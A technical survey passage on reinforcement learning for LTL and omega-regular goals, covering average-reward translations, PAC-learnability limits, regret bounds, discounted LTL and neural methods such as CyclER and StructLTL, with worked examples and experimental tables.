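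Absolute liveness specifications still form a large class. Joining two of them with "or" gives another, as does joining them with "and" unless no word satisfies both. The class includes goals of the form "for some k, eventually always aₖ and infinitely often bₖ", and no fixed number of parity priorities is enough for all of these. In a communicating environment, the best satisfaction probability for any absolute liveness goal is either 0 or 1, because an agent that can reach an accepting end component can reach it with probability 1.

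### Experiments with and without resets

Kazemi and colleagues tested their method on ten communicating environments with 4 to 2,592 states. Their program also resets the automaton, with the same penalty, whenever it enters a state from which it can no longer accept. This doesn't change which policies are best, but it keeps the learner from wasting steps after acceptance has become impossible.

They compared the method with Hahn and colleagues' random endings and Bozkurt and colleagues' two discounts, without returning the environment to its starting state. For each method and environment, they drew 200 combinations of parameters at random from wide ranges and trained with each for 10 million steps. In many of the environments, every policy learned by the earlier methods had a satisfaction probability of 0. In every environment, at least one combination for the new method reached probability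 1.

One success in 200 is a weak standard, and someone without a model checker would have trouble telling which combination had succeeded. The comparison also can't separate the effect of average rewards from that of automaton resets, because the earlier methods had neither. A discounted method with automaton resets might have done well too.

In a second comparison, the researchers allowed the earlier methods to reset the environment and tuned every method by hand. A model checker confirmed that all the learned policies were optimal. The table gives training times in seconds, averaged over five runs, for six of the ten environments:

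| Environment | States in product | Average reward, no resets | Random endings, with resets | Two discounts, with resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| frozenSmall | 64 | 0.99 | 20.23 | 9.88 |
| grid5x5 | 100 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 1.02 |
| windyStoch | 390 | 2.97 | 3.91 | 2.53 |
| adverse | 507 | 8.51 | 7.09 | 12.56 |
| doublegrid | 5,183 | 16.43 | 3.45 | 3.09 |
| busyRingMC4 | 15,426 | 6.08 | 3.94 | 2.33 |

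Across the ten environments, the average-reward method was the fastest in three, tied in one and slower than at least one of the other two methods in six. On doublegrid, it took about five times as long as either. These results support the researchers' description of the method as competitive, given that it had to recover from its own mistakes, but resets still seem worth using where they are available. A penalty of −1 was enough in eight environments, but doublegrid used −2 and adverse used −150.

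### A goal and an outside reward

A designer may want the robot to earn as much reward as possible while satisfying its goal. Kazemi and colleagues treat this as a lexicographic problem, where the robot maximizes the probability of satisfying the goal first and an external average reward second.

In the two-room example with the goal GF a, suppose the robot earns 1 for each step it stays in the room without the label, and nothing for staying in room a or moving between rooms. It then earns the most by always staying in the unlabeled room, which fails the goal, even though always staying in room a would satisfy it.

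A robot that earns for k steps, visits room a and comes back has two unpaid moves in every k + 2 steps, so it satisfies the goal with an average reward of

k / (k + 2)

This is 0.8 for k = 8 and 0.99 for k = 198. No fixed k gives 1, and neither does any other finite-memory policy that keeps returning to room a forever, since it must visit the room with some positive frequency.

But the robot can achieve both in full if it visits room a less and less often. Suppose it earns for one step before its first visit, two before its second, three before its third and so on. After K rounds, it has earned K(K + 1)/2 in K(K + 1)/2 + 2K steps, an average of (K + 1)/(K + 5). This approaches 1 as K grows, and the visits never stop. The robot has to remember which round it is in, so the memory it needs grows without limit.

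To learn a policy of this kind, Kazemi and colleagues add one bit to the product. While the bit is 0, the agent receives the outside reward. On each step, the bit changes to 1 with a small probability β. While the bit is 1, the agent receives the outside reward minus an amount large enough to make every step worse than any step with the bit at 0. An accepting transition changes the bit back to 0, so the agent must be able to reach one whenever the bit changes to 1. Two heavily penalized reset actions, one for the automaton and one for the bit, keep the product communicating.

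In the two rooms, the robot collects outside reward for 1/β steps on average between inspections and then makes two moves without reward, so its average outside reward is 1/(1 + 2β). This is about 0.98 for β = 0.01 and 0.998 for β = 0.001. In general, for any ε > 0, if β is small enough and the penalty is large enough for that β, the best positional policy on the product maximises the satisfaction probability and comes within ε of the best outside reward. If the designer lets β shrink towards 0 while the trained agent runs, the policy achieves the best outside reward exactly, but it needs unbounded memory.

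In seven small case studies, with 2 to 28 environment states, every learned policy satisfied its goal with probability 1. The outside reward was 0.999 out of 1 on the two-room example. It was within 0.004 of the best value, 0, on five grids, and 0.1 below the best value on the "vessels" task.

### Every omega-regular goal, with more memory

*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (Le et al., 2024) translates all omega-regular goals into average rewards, including goals that a single mistake can violate. The translation doesn't require a communicating environment. No such translation into ordinary discounted rewards exists.

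Le and colleagues first show that the rewards need memory. Suppose a car can stay where it is or drive to a petrol station and back, and its goal is to visit the station exactly once. A car that goes once and a car that never goes both end up staying in the same place forever. If the reward depends only on the current move, both have the same average reward, though only one meets the goal. They therefore use reward machines, which have finite memory. The rewards from these machines depend on the environment's states and actions as well as the automaton's transitions, unlike the rewards in Hahn and colleagues' impossibility result for Rabin conditions.

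The translation is simplest if the designer knows which transitions are possible, even without knowing their probabilities. The machine selects accepting end components in which each state has exactly one permitted action. In the three-room building without stairs, for example, it selects the slow crossing in the hall and the only move from the charger. The robot then receives a reward of 1 on every step, accepting or not, as long as it keeps to these actions. If it ever deviates, it receives 0 from then on.

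Every run therefore has a long-run average of either 0 or 1. A policy that accepts on every tenth step can earn as much as one that accepts on every step, which removes the advantage of the gamble. With this machine, a policy's average reward can be lower than its satisfaction probability. For example, a robot that takes the ramp once and then always crosses slowly has a satisfaction probability of 0.9 but an average reward of 0. The average reward is never higher than the satisfaction probability, though, and the highest values of the two are equal, so a policy within 0.02 of the best average reward is also within 0.02 of the best satisfaction probability. Eventual discounting does not guarantee this.

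If the designer doesn't know which transitions are possible, the machine records every transition the agent has seen and selects components from those. An agent that has deviated can get rewards again after it discovers a new transition. The machine's memory is finite but can be exponentially large. The product of the building with the Home and Away automaton has ten possible transitions, so the machine may have to distinguish up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sets of them. If the transitions are known, the machine needs only one more state than the automaton.

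For recurrence goals, Wagner and colleagues use a more compact reduction. Their algorithm estimates the largest end components from samples and merges each into a single state, where the agent can leave or stay forever. Staying earns an average reward of 1 if the component contains a target state and 0 otherwise. An agent that stays can pick the component's permitted actions at random. The algorithm needs a simulator that can sample any action in any state.

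The learning algorithm of Le and colleagues also needs a simulator. Differential Q-learning has no guarantee here, because the agent can't forget a transition it has seen, so the product with the reward machine is generally not communicating. The algorithm solves a series of discounted problems. In round k, it uses a discount factor of 1 − 1/k and looks for a policy within 1/k of the best discounted return, with a failure probability of at most 1/k². The expected number of failed rounds is therefore at most 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, or about 1.64, so with probability 1 only finitely many rounds fail. As the discount factor rises and the permitted error shrinks, the successful rounds eventually produce only policies with the best average reward, which also have the best satisfaction probability.

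This guarantee holds only in the limit. With probability 1, there is a round after which every policy is optimal, but the algorithm can't detect when it has reached that round, and the theorem doesn't bound how long this takes. Unlike Kazemi and colleagues' method, this one doesn't let an agent learn in one unbroken run. Le and colleagues report no experiments, so it is unclear whether the exponentially large memory would be manageable in practice.

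## What finite experience can establish about an infinite goal

Le and colleagues' algorithm can't detect when it has succeeded, partly because no finite stretch of behaviour proves or refutes GF a. Given the exact transition probabilities, a learner could compute the satisfaction probability from the end components instead of judging single runs. But finite experience gives only estimates of the transition probabilities, and for recurrence even a very good estimate may not be enough, because the satisfaction probability can depend on whether a transition probability is exactly 0.

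### A failure too rare to notice

Suppose two lifts, one red and one blue, replace both ways across the hall in the three-room building. One lift always takes the robot to the charger in a single step. The other does the same, except that it drops the robot into the cellar with probability 10⁻⁶ per ride. Nobody knows which lift is which.

A thousand test rides in the faulty lift all succeed with probability (1 − 10⁻⁶)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.999. But a robot that uses this lift forever falls with probability 1, so its satisfaction probability is 0, compared with 1 for the safe lift. A tester would need about 3 million rides for a 95 percent chance of seeing a fall. At the 95 percent level, a thousand successful rides rule out only fall probabilities above about 0.003 per ride, which is good evidence that the next ten rides will succeed but no evidence that infinitely many will.

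The satisfaction probability of always using the lift therefore stays at 0 as the fall probability shrinks towards 0, then jumps to 1 when the fall probability is exactly 0. Discounted return has no such jump. With a reward of 1 for each visit to the charger and γ = 0.99, always using the safe lift gives a return of 50.251, and always using the faulty one gives 50.249.

### Probably approximately correct learning

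The usual standard for learning from finite data is PAC learning, short for "probably approximately correct". The designer chooses a tolerated shortfall ε and a tolerated chance of failure δ. An algorithm PAC-learns a goal if, after a number of samples N fixed in advance, it finds a policy within ε of the best one with probability at least 1 − δ. N may depend on ε, δ, the goal and the numbers of states and actions, usually as a polynomial in all of these except the goal. It cannot depend on the transition probabilities, since the learner doesn't know them. PAC algorithms exist for discounted reward.

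The lifts show that none exists for GF charger:

1. Unless it falls, the robot rides a lift infinitely often. If the red lift is faulty, a policy succeeds only if it eventually stops using red, and if the blue lift is faulty, only if it eventually stops using blue. It can't stop using both, so its satisfaction probabilities in the two cases add up to at most 1. The best possible value is 1 in each case, so for ε below 1/2 no policy is within ε of the best in both.
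2. Let p be the chance of a fall per ride in the faulty lift. With probability at least (1 − p)ᴺ, the learner sees no fall in N steps. The two cases then look identical, so in at least one of them it chooses a bad policy with probability 1/2 or more.
3. So δ must be at least (1 − p)ᴺ/2, which gives N ≥ log(2δ)/log(1 − p).

For δ = 0.1, this is 1.6 million steps if p is 10⁻⁶ and 1.6 billion if p is 10⁻⁹. No N fixed in advance is large enough for every p.

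### Which goals escape

*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Cambridge Yang, Michael Littman and Michael Carbin, first posted in 2021) proves the same lower bound for every LTL goal that is not finitary. A formula is finitary if, for some horizon H, the first H symbols of any word determine whether the word satisfies it. For example, a ∧ X a has a horizon of 2. LTL formulas are PAC-learnable exactly when they are finitary, which rules out G a and F a as well as GF a and FG a.

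The proof needs a pair of environments like the two lift cases for each excluded formula. It uses what the paper calls uncommittable words. A word that satisfies the formula and eventually repeats some block forever is uncommittable if switching to some fixed ending would make it violate the formula, however many repetitions came first. For GF a, the word a^ω is uncommittable because any finite number of a's followed by b^ω violates the formula.

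The environment starts in a loop that produces the block. At the end of each round, one action leads with probability p to a place where the block repeats forever, and the other leads with probability p to a place that produces the bad ending. With probability 1 − p, either action leads round the loop again. A second environment swaps the two actions. Every policy leaves the loop with probability 1, and its satisfaction probabilities in the two environments add up to 1. The argument about the lifts then applies.

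A violating word can also be uncommittable, if switching to some fixed ending satisfies the formula no matter how many times the word's block has repeated, as with b^ω for F a. Every formula that isn't finitary has an uncommittable word of one kind or the other. In a deterministic Rabin automaton for a formula that is not a guarantee property, some reachable accepting cycle must have a path to a rejecting cycle. Otherwise, every run that entered an accepting cycle would be certain to satisfy the formula, which would make it a guarantee property. The accepting cycle gives the repeated block of an uncommittable satisfying word, and the rejecting cycle gives the bad ending. A formula that is not a safety property has an uncommittable violating word. These two cases cover every formula that isn't finitary, because a formula that is both a safety and a guarantee property is finitary.

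For a finitary goal, the learner can add the labels seen so far to the state, assign a reward at the horizon and use a known PAC algorithm for tasks of fixed length. "Never away from the charger for more than ten steps during the first 10,000 steps" is such a goal. Over 1,000 rides, the faulty lift lowers the robot's probability of success by only 0.001, so failing to identify it does little harm. The theorem matters to the extent that the designer means "forever", or at least a time much longer than any practical test.

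The paper also tests 15 learners, combining five reward schemes with three algorithms. The schemes include random endings, biased discounting and two discounts. In the simpler of its two tasks, the agent had to reach a state h. One action led there with probability p, the other led to a dead end with probability p, and otherwise the agent stayed where it was. For each p between 0.1 and 0.001, the chance of learning a policy within 0.1 of the best rose from 0 to 1 as the number of samples grew, but smaller values of p required more samples. The paper calls the increase in required samples exponential, although its lower bound is only proportional to 1/p, rising from 16 samples at p = 0.1 to about 1,600 at p = 0.001. Both tasks involved reaching a state once, so they illustrate the theorem but don't test recurrence directly.

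### Why a translation into rewards does not help

Discounted reward is PAC-learnable, but Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) proved in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* that no robust translation can turn the goal into discounted rewards to learn from. Their broad definition lets a translation add states, actions and random events to the environment, as automata and random endings do. The translation must work without knowledge of the transition probabilities, and each step of the new environment may use at most a bounded number of steps in the old one. It is robust if, for every ε, there is an ε′ such that any policy within ε′ of the best reward is also within ε of the best satisfaction probability.

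The proof is for a safety goal, but the argument also works for GF charger. Suppose the hall has one lift and a fire door. In building A, the lift never fails and the fire door always leads to the cellar. Building A also has an annex where the robot could use another charger safely forever, but there is no way into it. In building B, the lift drops the robot into the cellar with probability 10⁻⁶ per ride, and the fire door leads to the annex with probability 10⁻⁶. The best policy in A always takes the lift and succeeds with probability 1. That policy is certain to fail in B, where the best policy goes straight through the fire door and succeeds with probability 10⁻⁶.

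Now suppose a robust translation exists:

1. The buildings differ only in their transition probabilities, so the translation gives them the same rewards.
2. In B, the policy with the highest discounted reward must use the fire door, or the translation would be wrong there.
3. Discounted reward changes only slightly when the probabilities do. If we replace 10⁻⁶ with a small enough number, the fire-door policy also earns nearly the best reward in A.
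4. By robustness, this policy must then be nearly the best for the goal in A. But its satisfaction probability there is 0.

This doesn't contradict the convergence theorems for ζ and γ, because in those theorems the parameter can depend on the environment. Each building has some ζ that works, but it may have to be arbitrarily close to 1, so no single value works for all buildings. In building B, for instance, with random endings, the fire door ranks above the lift only if 1 − ζ is below about 10⁻¹². If the two small probabilities were 10⁻⁹ instead of 10⁻⁶, 1 − ζ would have to be below about 10⁻¹⁸.

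Average reward has a related limit. Alur and colleagues show that for GF b, no reward machine that reads only the labels can rank policies correctly by average reward in every MDP, again because a risky policy with frequent b's can earn more than a safe one with rare b's. The reward machines of Le and colleagues avoid this limit by also reading the environment's states and actions. Their algorithm converges to the best policy for every LTL goal without prior knowledge of the probabilities; the 2021 paper had left open whether any learner could do this. The PAC theorem still rules out any advance bound on how long convergence takes.

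### Knowing how long to watch

The impossibility result lets N depend only on ε, δ, the goal and the size of the environment. Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023), in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, also let it depend on the ε-recurrence time. For a positional policy, this is the smallest T such that, with probability at least 1 − ε, a run of T steps makes at least two visits to every state of some end component in which the policy can settle. Such a run has already shown the behaviour that it would repeat forever. The ε-recurrence time of an MDP is the largest value over its positional policies.

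For ε = 0.05 and a start in the hall, the policies discussed so far have these values:

| Policy | Where it settles | ε-recurrence time |
|---|---|---|
| Always cross slowly | hall and charger | 9 steps |
| Always take the ramp | cellar | 58 steps |
| Always take the faulty lift | cellar | about 6 million steps |

The ε-recurrence time, which measures what the old bound left out, is therefore 58 steps for the original building and about 6 million for the building with two lifts.

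Given T, the algorithm of Perez and colleagues, called ω-PAC, builds a model of the environment:

1. It counts how often it has tried each action in each state. After k tries, it trusts the observed frequencies. Until then, it assumes that the action leads to permanent success.
2. It computes the best policy for this optimistic model and follows it for T steps from the starting state.
3. It updates the model and repeats, stopping when its policy can no longer reach an insufficiently tried action within T steps.

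The optimism makes untried actions attractive, so the agent explores them. For n states and m actions, the required number of tries is

k = ln(2nm/δ) × (nT)² / (2ε²)

With this k, the final policy is within 6ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ, and the total number of samples is polynomial in n, m, T, 1/ε and 1/δ. The designer must know n, m and an upper bound on T. The agent must be able to return to its starting state, but it doesn't need a list of the possible transitions.

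Perez and colleagues tried this on a small grid with a trap, where the agent had to visit two cells infinitely often. The product had 12 states and 4 actions, and T was 19. For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the formula requires about 71 million tries of each action in each state to guarantee a policy within 0.3 of the best. Training took about 40 minutes, and every policy they observed was optimal. On a chain of eight states, with 20 runs for each value of k, a much smaller k was usually enough. The guarantee is sound, but even for tiny problems it requires far more tries than are usually needed.

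A designer is unlikely to know T, but may know a lower bound on the positive transition probabilities. Perez and colleagues show that if the smallest positive probability is p_min, then

T ≤ 2n × log(ε/2) / log(1 − p_minⁿ)

For the paper's grid, where p_min is 0.2, this bound is about 22 billion steps, while the true value is 19. Since the sample bound grows roughly as T³, knowing p_min alone doesn't give a usable number.

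### Regret, and guesses that improve

A learner can also use p_min to find out which transitions are possible. If every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.001, a learner that tries an action 4,603 times has less than a 1 percent chance of missing any given transition. Once the learner knows the possible transitions, it can identify the accepting end components, and only the problem of reaching them remains.

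Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani (2024), in *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Specifications*, take this route. They measure learning by regret, the total satisfaction probability that the learner gives up while it is still learning. If v* is the best satisfaction probability and v_k is that of the policy used in episode k, the regret after K episodes is

R(K) = (v* − v₁) + (v* − v₂) + … + (v* − v_K)

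In each episode, the algorithm finds the environments consistent with its data and follows the best policy for the most favorable one. The episode ends when the agent reaches an accepting component or runs out of time, and the agent returns to the start each time it enters a bad state. The time limits grow slowly from episode to episode. With high probability, the regret over K episodes grows in proportion to √K, apart from logarithmic factors, so the average regret per episode tends to 0. The designer must know the states, the actions and a positive lower bound on the transition probabilities, and the learner needs resets.

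Unlike a convergence theorem, this gives a bound after any finite number of episodes, but the constants are large. With three states, two actions, δ = 0.05 and episodes of at most 100 steps, the largest term of the bound exceeds K until K reaches about 24 million. Regret can never exceed K, so the bound is uninformative before then. The algorithm itself did better in an experiment by Majumdar and colleagues, converging in fewer episodes than ω-PAC on a grid where the agent had to reach a goal and avoid bad states.

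A learner without such knowledge can start with a guess and improve it. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026) gives an algorithm that does this for goals of the form F a. The algorithm refines its estimates of parameters such as the minimum transition probability, meets the conditions for PAC learning with increasing accuracy, and reaches exact optimality in the limit. The designer doesn't need to know anything about the probabilities in advance, but gets no bound on how long it will take to learn a good policy.

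A learner can also report how much it has established so far. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* cites a method by Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger that runs for a set time and returns a policy with an error bound ε. In the worst case ε is 1, which tells the user that the policy has no guarantee.

### Goals that finite experience can settle

The remaining option is to change the goal. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023), in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, give a condition for PAC-learnability that depends only on the goal. They treat a goal as a function that assigns a score to each infinite sequence. The goal is uniformly continuous if, for every ε > 0, there is a horizon H such that any two sequences with the same first H steps have scores within ε of each other. Every such goal is PAC-learnable, because the learner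 can ignore what happens after step H. Their definition of PAC-learnable doesn't require the number of samples to be polynomial. Uniform continuity is sufficient for PAC-learnability but not necessary.

For any ε > 0, there is a finite H such that the first H steps determine the total discounted reward to within ε. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, γ is 0.99 and we scale the total to at most 1, then H = 459 is enough for ε = 0.01. No H is enough for recurrence, because no finite beginning determines whether a word scores 1 or 0.

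Some of the reward schemes that stand in for recurrence are learnable from finite experience, and others are not. Yang and colleagues prove that the two-discount scheme is learnable for any fixed setting of its parameters. With γ = 0.99999 and ε = 0.01, its horizon is about 460,000 steps. But the guarantee covers only the discounted value, and how closely that value matches the satisfaction probability depends on the unknown environment.

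Random endings and biased discounting are different, because they don't discount the steps before the first accepting visit. Suppose the agent starts in a non-accepting loop, from which one action leads with probability p to permanent acceptance and the other with probability p to a dead end. Under both schemes, the two actions are worth 1 and 0 after scaling, however small p is, so the lower bound for recurrence applies here too. This example shows that *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* was too broad in conjecturing that all such schemes are learnable at fixed settings.

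Alur, Bastani and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL*, put the discount into the logic itself. Formulas then have values between 0 and 1. F a is worth λⁿ if a first holds after n steps, and G a is worth 1 − λⁿ if a first fails after n steps, where λ is below 1. The value of GF a depends on the worst gap between a's. If a gap starts at step n and lasts m steps, its cost is λⁿ(1 − λᵐ), and the formula is worth 1 minus the largest such cost. For λ = 0.99, this gives:

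| Run of the robot | Discounted value of GF charger | Satisfies ordinary GF charger |
|---|---|---|
| Returns every second step forever | 0.99 | yes |
| Returns every second step for 1,000 steps, then never again | 0.99 | no |
| Makes its first return after 100 steps, then every second step forever | 0.37 | yes |

The discounted goal gives a robot that eventually fails the same value as one that never does, and a much higher value than one with a slow start. This also makes the goal learnable, because both lifts are nearly optimal at λ = 0.99 and the learner no longer has to find out which one is faulty. That value of λ may suit a machine whose first few hundred steps matter most. A machine that should run for years needs a λ much closer to 1, and the horizon grows in proportion to 1/(1 − λ).

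The designer has to choose the discount factors but doesn't need to know the transition probabilities. The method in the general proof of learnability cuts the task off at a horizon T and stores the whole history of labels up to that point. This is impractical because with two possible labels and T = 459, there are about 10¹³⁸ histories. If all the operators share one discount factor, Alur and colleagues can instead translate the formula into a finite reward machine and use ordinary discounted learning. With different factors, the best policy may need unlimited memory, for example to count how long one event took before deciding how long to wait for the next.

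Interpreting formulas over finite words also makes learning possible, but Alur and colleagues point out that it removes the difference between recurrence (GF a) and persistence (FG a). On a finite word, both formulas mean only that a holds at the last step.

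## Training neural networks on Büchi goals

Most of the learners described so far keep a table with one value for each action in each product state. The joint angles of a robot arm vary continuously, so no table can list them all, and researchers train neural networks instead. A network can generalise from states it has seen to similar ones, but it still needs some reward to learn from. With a Büchi goal, the reward arrives only at accepting states, and an untrained agent may never reach one.

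Suppose a robot must keep visiting a red, a yellow and a green region, and its automaton accepts once per round. If random movement completes each leg of the round within an episode with probability 0.05, it completes the whole round in about one episode in 8,000. Every other episode earns 0, whether the robot visited two regions or none. In *Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance*, Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening (2019) included the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* among their tests because the well-known deep-learning agent DQN had scored no points in it.

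Nondeterministic automata make the problem worse because, early in training, the agent also makes the automaton's choices at random. For the goal FG a, if the agent jumps too early, the next b leaves the run stuck, and nothing the agent does afterwards earns a reward.

### Paying for each part of a round

A generalized Büchi condition has several accepting sets, so an agent can receive a reward for each set instead of one for the whole round. Hasanbeig and co-authors introduced a reward of this kind, which pays for a transition only if it belongs to a set that the agent has not yet visited in the current round. Oura, Sakakibara and Ushio (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning of Control Policy for Linear Temporal Logic Specifications*, added the record of visited sets to the automaton's state. For GF a ∧ GF b, the record is a pair of bits, one for a and one for b. When both would be 1, the round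 is over and both return to 0:

| Symbol read | Record before | Reward | Record after |
|---|---|---|---|
| b | (0, 0) | 1 | (0, 1) |
| b | (0, 1) | 0 | (0, 1) |
| n (neither) | (0, 1) | 0 | (0, 1) |
| a | (0, 1) | 1, round complete | (0, 0) |
| a | (0, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) |
| b | (1, 0) | 1, round complete | (0, 0) |

The counting construction fixes the order of the visits, so the first two b's would not count and the agent would receive one reward in these six steps instead of four. But keeping the record requires a larger automaton. With k accepting sets, the record has 2ᵏ − 1 possible values, while the counting construction needs k copies. For ten sets, that is 1,023 values compared with 10 copies.

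Oura and colleagues tested the record in a building with a corridor and eight rooms. The robot had to keep entering two of the rooms from the corridor and never enter four of the others. Without the record, the automaton stays in the same state for as long as the robot avoids the forbidden rooms, so a deterministic policy picks the same door every time. Q-learning failed in this way with the earlier reward, but with the record it learned to alternate between the two rooms. It also learned faster with the record than with an automaton that has a single accepting set, although both eventually produced a policy that satisfied the goal. A robot that chose between the two doors at random would have succeeded without the record, so the failure matters less for algorithms that learn randomised policies, as many neural ones do.

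More frequent rewards don't solve the problem of the gamble. Oura and colleagues prove that, for a discount factor close enough to 1, the best policy satisfies the goal with positive probability if any positional policy does, but they don't prove that it does so with the highest possible probability. Biased discounting would suit these rewards. With probability 1, a successful run collects infinitely many of them and a failed run only finitely many, so discounting only after each reward would give every successful run the same total.

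### Reusing steps and rewarding progress

Voloshin and colleagues combined eventual discounting with counterfactual experience replay. The automaton's state doesn't affect how the environment responds to an ordinary action, so a move the robot makes while the automaton is in one state could have occurred with it in any other. The learner can therefore work out the next automaton state and the reward for every possible current state, and train on all of them. With the 47-state automaton from the nursery task, a single step gives 47 training examples. A step into the green region earns a reward when replayed from the automaton state in which only green is missing, even if the robot has never been to red or yellow.

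But the robot still has no reason to head for red first until the value of that last step has spread back through the earlier legs. Shah, Voloshin and colleagues (2025), in *LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay*, reward progress through the automaton directly. Their method, CyclER, works as follows:

1. Before training, a search of the automaton lists the paths from the initial state to an accepting state, and from each accepting state to the next, leaving out paths with detours.
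2. The agent completes an episode. On a path with n transitions, each transition is worth 1/n the first time the agent takes it after its last accepting visit.
3. At each accepting visit, and at the end of the episode, the method finds the path with the highest total for the stretch just completed. It then assigns that path's rewards to the steps that earned them.

Suppose the robot reaches red, then green, and runs out of time. The path "red, green, yellow" gives a total of 2/3. The path "red, then green and yellow together" gives 1/2, and "all three together" gives 0. The robot therefore receives 1/3 for reaching red and 1/3 for reaching green. The other two paths are impossible if the regions don't overlap, but the learner doesn't have this information in advance, so the method picks the path afterwards.

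A robot that only steps in and out of the red region earns a single reward of 1/2, because the path "red, then green and yellow together" has the highest total in that case. An incomplete round always earns less than 1. A second version of the method also rewards moving closer to the next region, in proportion to the change in distance.

Shah and colleagues tested CyclER in three simulated environments with continuous movement. In Flat World, the agent had to keep visiting three regions and avoid a fourth. In Zones, it had to keep visiting four regions, and in Buttons it had to keep pressing two buttons without touching moving obstacles. Each environment also had an ordinary reward unrelated to the goal, such as small bonuses for visiting certain places. The agent maximised this reward plus λ times the reward for the Büchi goal. The table gives the average number of accepting visits per run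 for the best policies found in training:

| Method | Flat World | Zones | Buttons |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyclER | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| Counterfactual replay | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Counterfactual replay, no ordinary reward | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.6 |

In Flat World, the agent trained with counterfactual replay pursued the bonuses instead of the goal, collecting 103 units of ordinary reward against CyclER's 45. CyclER can fail in the same way if λ is too small. In a separate Flat World test, CyclER made no accepting visits at λ = 100 and about two at λ = 300 or 400.

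Only the Flat World comparison isolates the effect of rewarding progress through the automaton, because in the other two environments CyclER also used distances and counterfactual replay did not. But distances alone weren't enough, since two other methods that used them made no accepting visits in either environment. An average of two visits is modest for a goal that requires infinitely many. The agents could finish a round and start another, but the test ended soon after.

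### Automata with fewer chances to go wrong

The designer can also change the automaton. In their 2019 paper on good-for-MDPs automata, Hahn and colleagues name three properties that help a learner: few options at each choice, few occasions to choose, and the chance to correct a wrong choice later.

The number of options matters because an untrained agent has to guess. If success takes five correct choices in a row, random guessing succeeds on average once in 32 attempts with two options per choice and once in 16,807 with seven. Slim automata never have more than two options for each state and letter, but this limit can make them much larger. For a goal that combined five persistence properties, the slim automaton had 275 states and the limit-deterministic one had 7. With the same training settings, the agent learned an optimal policy with the slim automaton but not with the smaller one.

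A model with five boxes of 12 chocolates illustrates the advantage of choosing late. At each step the agent takes a chocolate from one box, and the goal is that the number left is eventually always odd. The number alternates between even and odd until a box is empty, after which the agent can keep it odd by reaching into the empty box forever. The usual limit-deterministic automaton allows a jump whenever the number is odd, which happens at least six times before any box is empty. An agent that jumped half the time would avoid jumping on all six occasions with probability 1/64. The slim automaton allows the jump only after two odd numbers in a row, which can't happen before a box is empty. The agent reliably learned an optimal policy with the slim automaton, but not with the usual one.

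Letting the agent correct its choices helps when early evidence is misleading. For the goal FG x ∨ GF y, a typical limit-deterministic automaton makes the agent commit permanently to one of the two conditions. Hahn and colleagues built a "forgiving" automaton by hand, in which the agent can try for FG x any number of times and still succeed if y keeps recurring.

A cart-pole experiment, in which a neural network had to balance a pole on a moving cart, compared the two types with a slim automaton. The goal was (FG x ∨ GF y) ∧ G safe. On the left two-thirds of the track, the label alternated between x and y at every step. The right third was always labelled y, but reaching it meant crossing a barrier, which failed with probability 1/3. The safe solution was to stay on the left and satisfy GF y, since y kept recurring there. An agent that committed to FG x on seeing x failed one step later,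 when the label changed to y.

The limit-deterministic and forgiving automata had four states each, and the slim one had eight. Hahn and colleagues trained the network with PPO, a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm, using the same settings for all three. They concluded from the learning curves that the choice of automaton matters. Each curve averages only three runs, on a task designed to mislead an agent that commits early, so the experiment is weak evidence about which type to choose in general. The forgiving automaton also had to be made by hand, and a designer with a long formula would need a program to do this.

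### One network for many formulas

All these methods train a new network for each goal. Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations*, train a single network to follow formulas that it never met in training. Their system, StructLTL, builds on DeepLTL, which Mathias Jackermeier and Alessandro Abate presented in 2025. StructLTL turns the accepting loops of an automaton into sequences of subgoals:

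1. A program translates the new formula into a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton.
2. A search from the current automaton state finds the paths that lead into a loop with an accepting state.
3. Each transition on a path becomes a pair of conditions, one to reach and one to avoid. Reaching the first moves the automaton along the path. The second covers labels that would lead to a dead end or undo earlier progress.
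4. The loop has no end, so the program cuts the sequence off after two rounds.
5. A second network estimates which sequence the agent is most likely to complete from its present position, and the agent follows that one. Whenever the automaton changes state, the search starts again.

For GF a ∧ GF b ∧ G ¬c, one such sequence is "reach a, reach b, reach a, reach b" while avoiding c throughout. The agent never finishes this sequence, because the new search after each subgoal adds more rounds.

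DeepLTL describes a subgoal by listing every combination of facts that would achieve it. StructLTL replaces the list with a short formula. For example, if the facts are a, b, c and d, the four combinations that include a but not c become a ∧ ¬c. A network that has learned about a and c separately can then apply this knowledge to their combination. The network also takes later subgoals into account while pursuing the current one.

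During training, the agent receives random sequences of one or two subgoals. It earns 1 for completing the sequence and −1 for meeting a condition it should avoid. To prepare for persistence goals, it practises jumping and then maintaining a condition for 30 or 60 steps, but no training episode contains an endless goal.

Jackermeier and colleagues tested the system in two simulated environments. In one, a robot moves between coloured zones, and all the green zones disappear once it enters a purple one. In the other, an agent carries crates and vases around a warehouse. They compared StructLTL with DeepLTL, with GenZ-LTL, which considers only one subgoal at a time, and with LTL2Action, which reads the formula directly without an automaton. They trained each system ten times and tested each trained network on 512 episodes per task. The average success rates on finite tasks, which an agent can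 complete, were:

| System | 8 zone tasks | 10 warehouse tasks |
|---|---|---|
| StructLTL | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| DeepLTL | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| GenZ-LTL | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| LTL2Action | 0.49 | 0.41 |

GenZ-LTL relies on a hand-designed simplification of the robot's observations that doesn't apply in the warehouse, so its second figure is for a version without that simplification. On the three zone tasks that required planning ahead, GenZ-LTL succeeded in 49 to 65 percent of episodes, compared with 92 to 94 percent for StructLTL.

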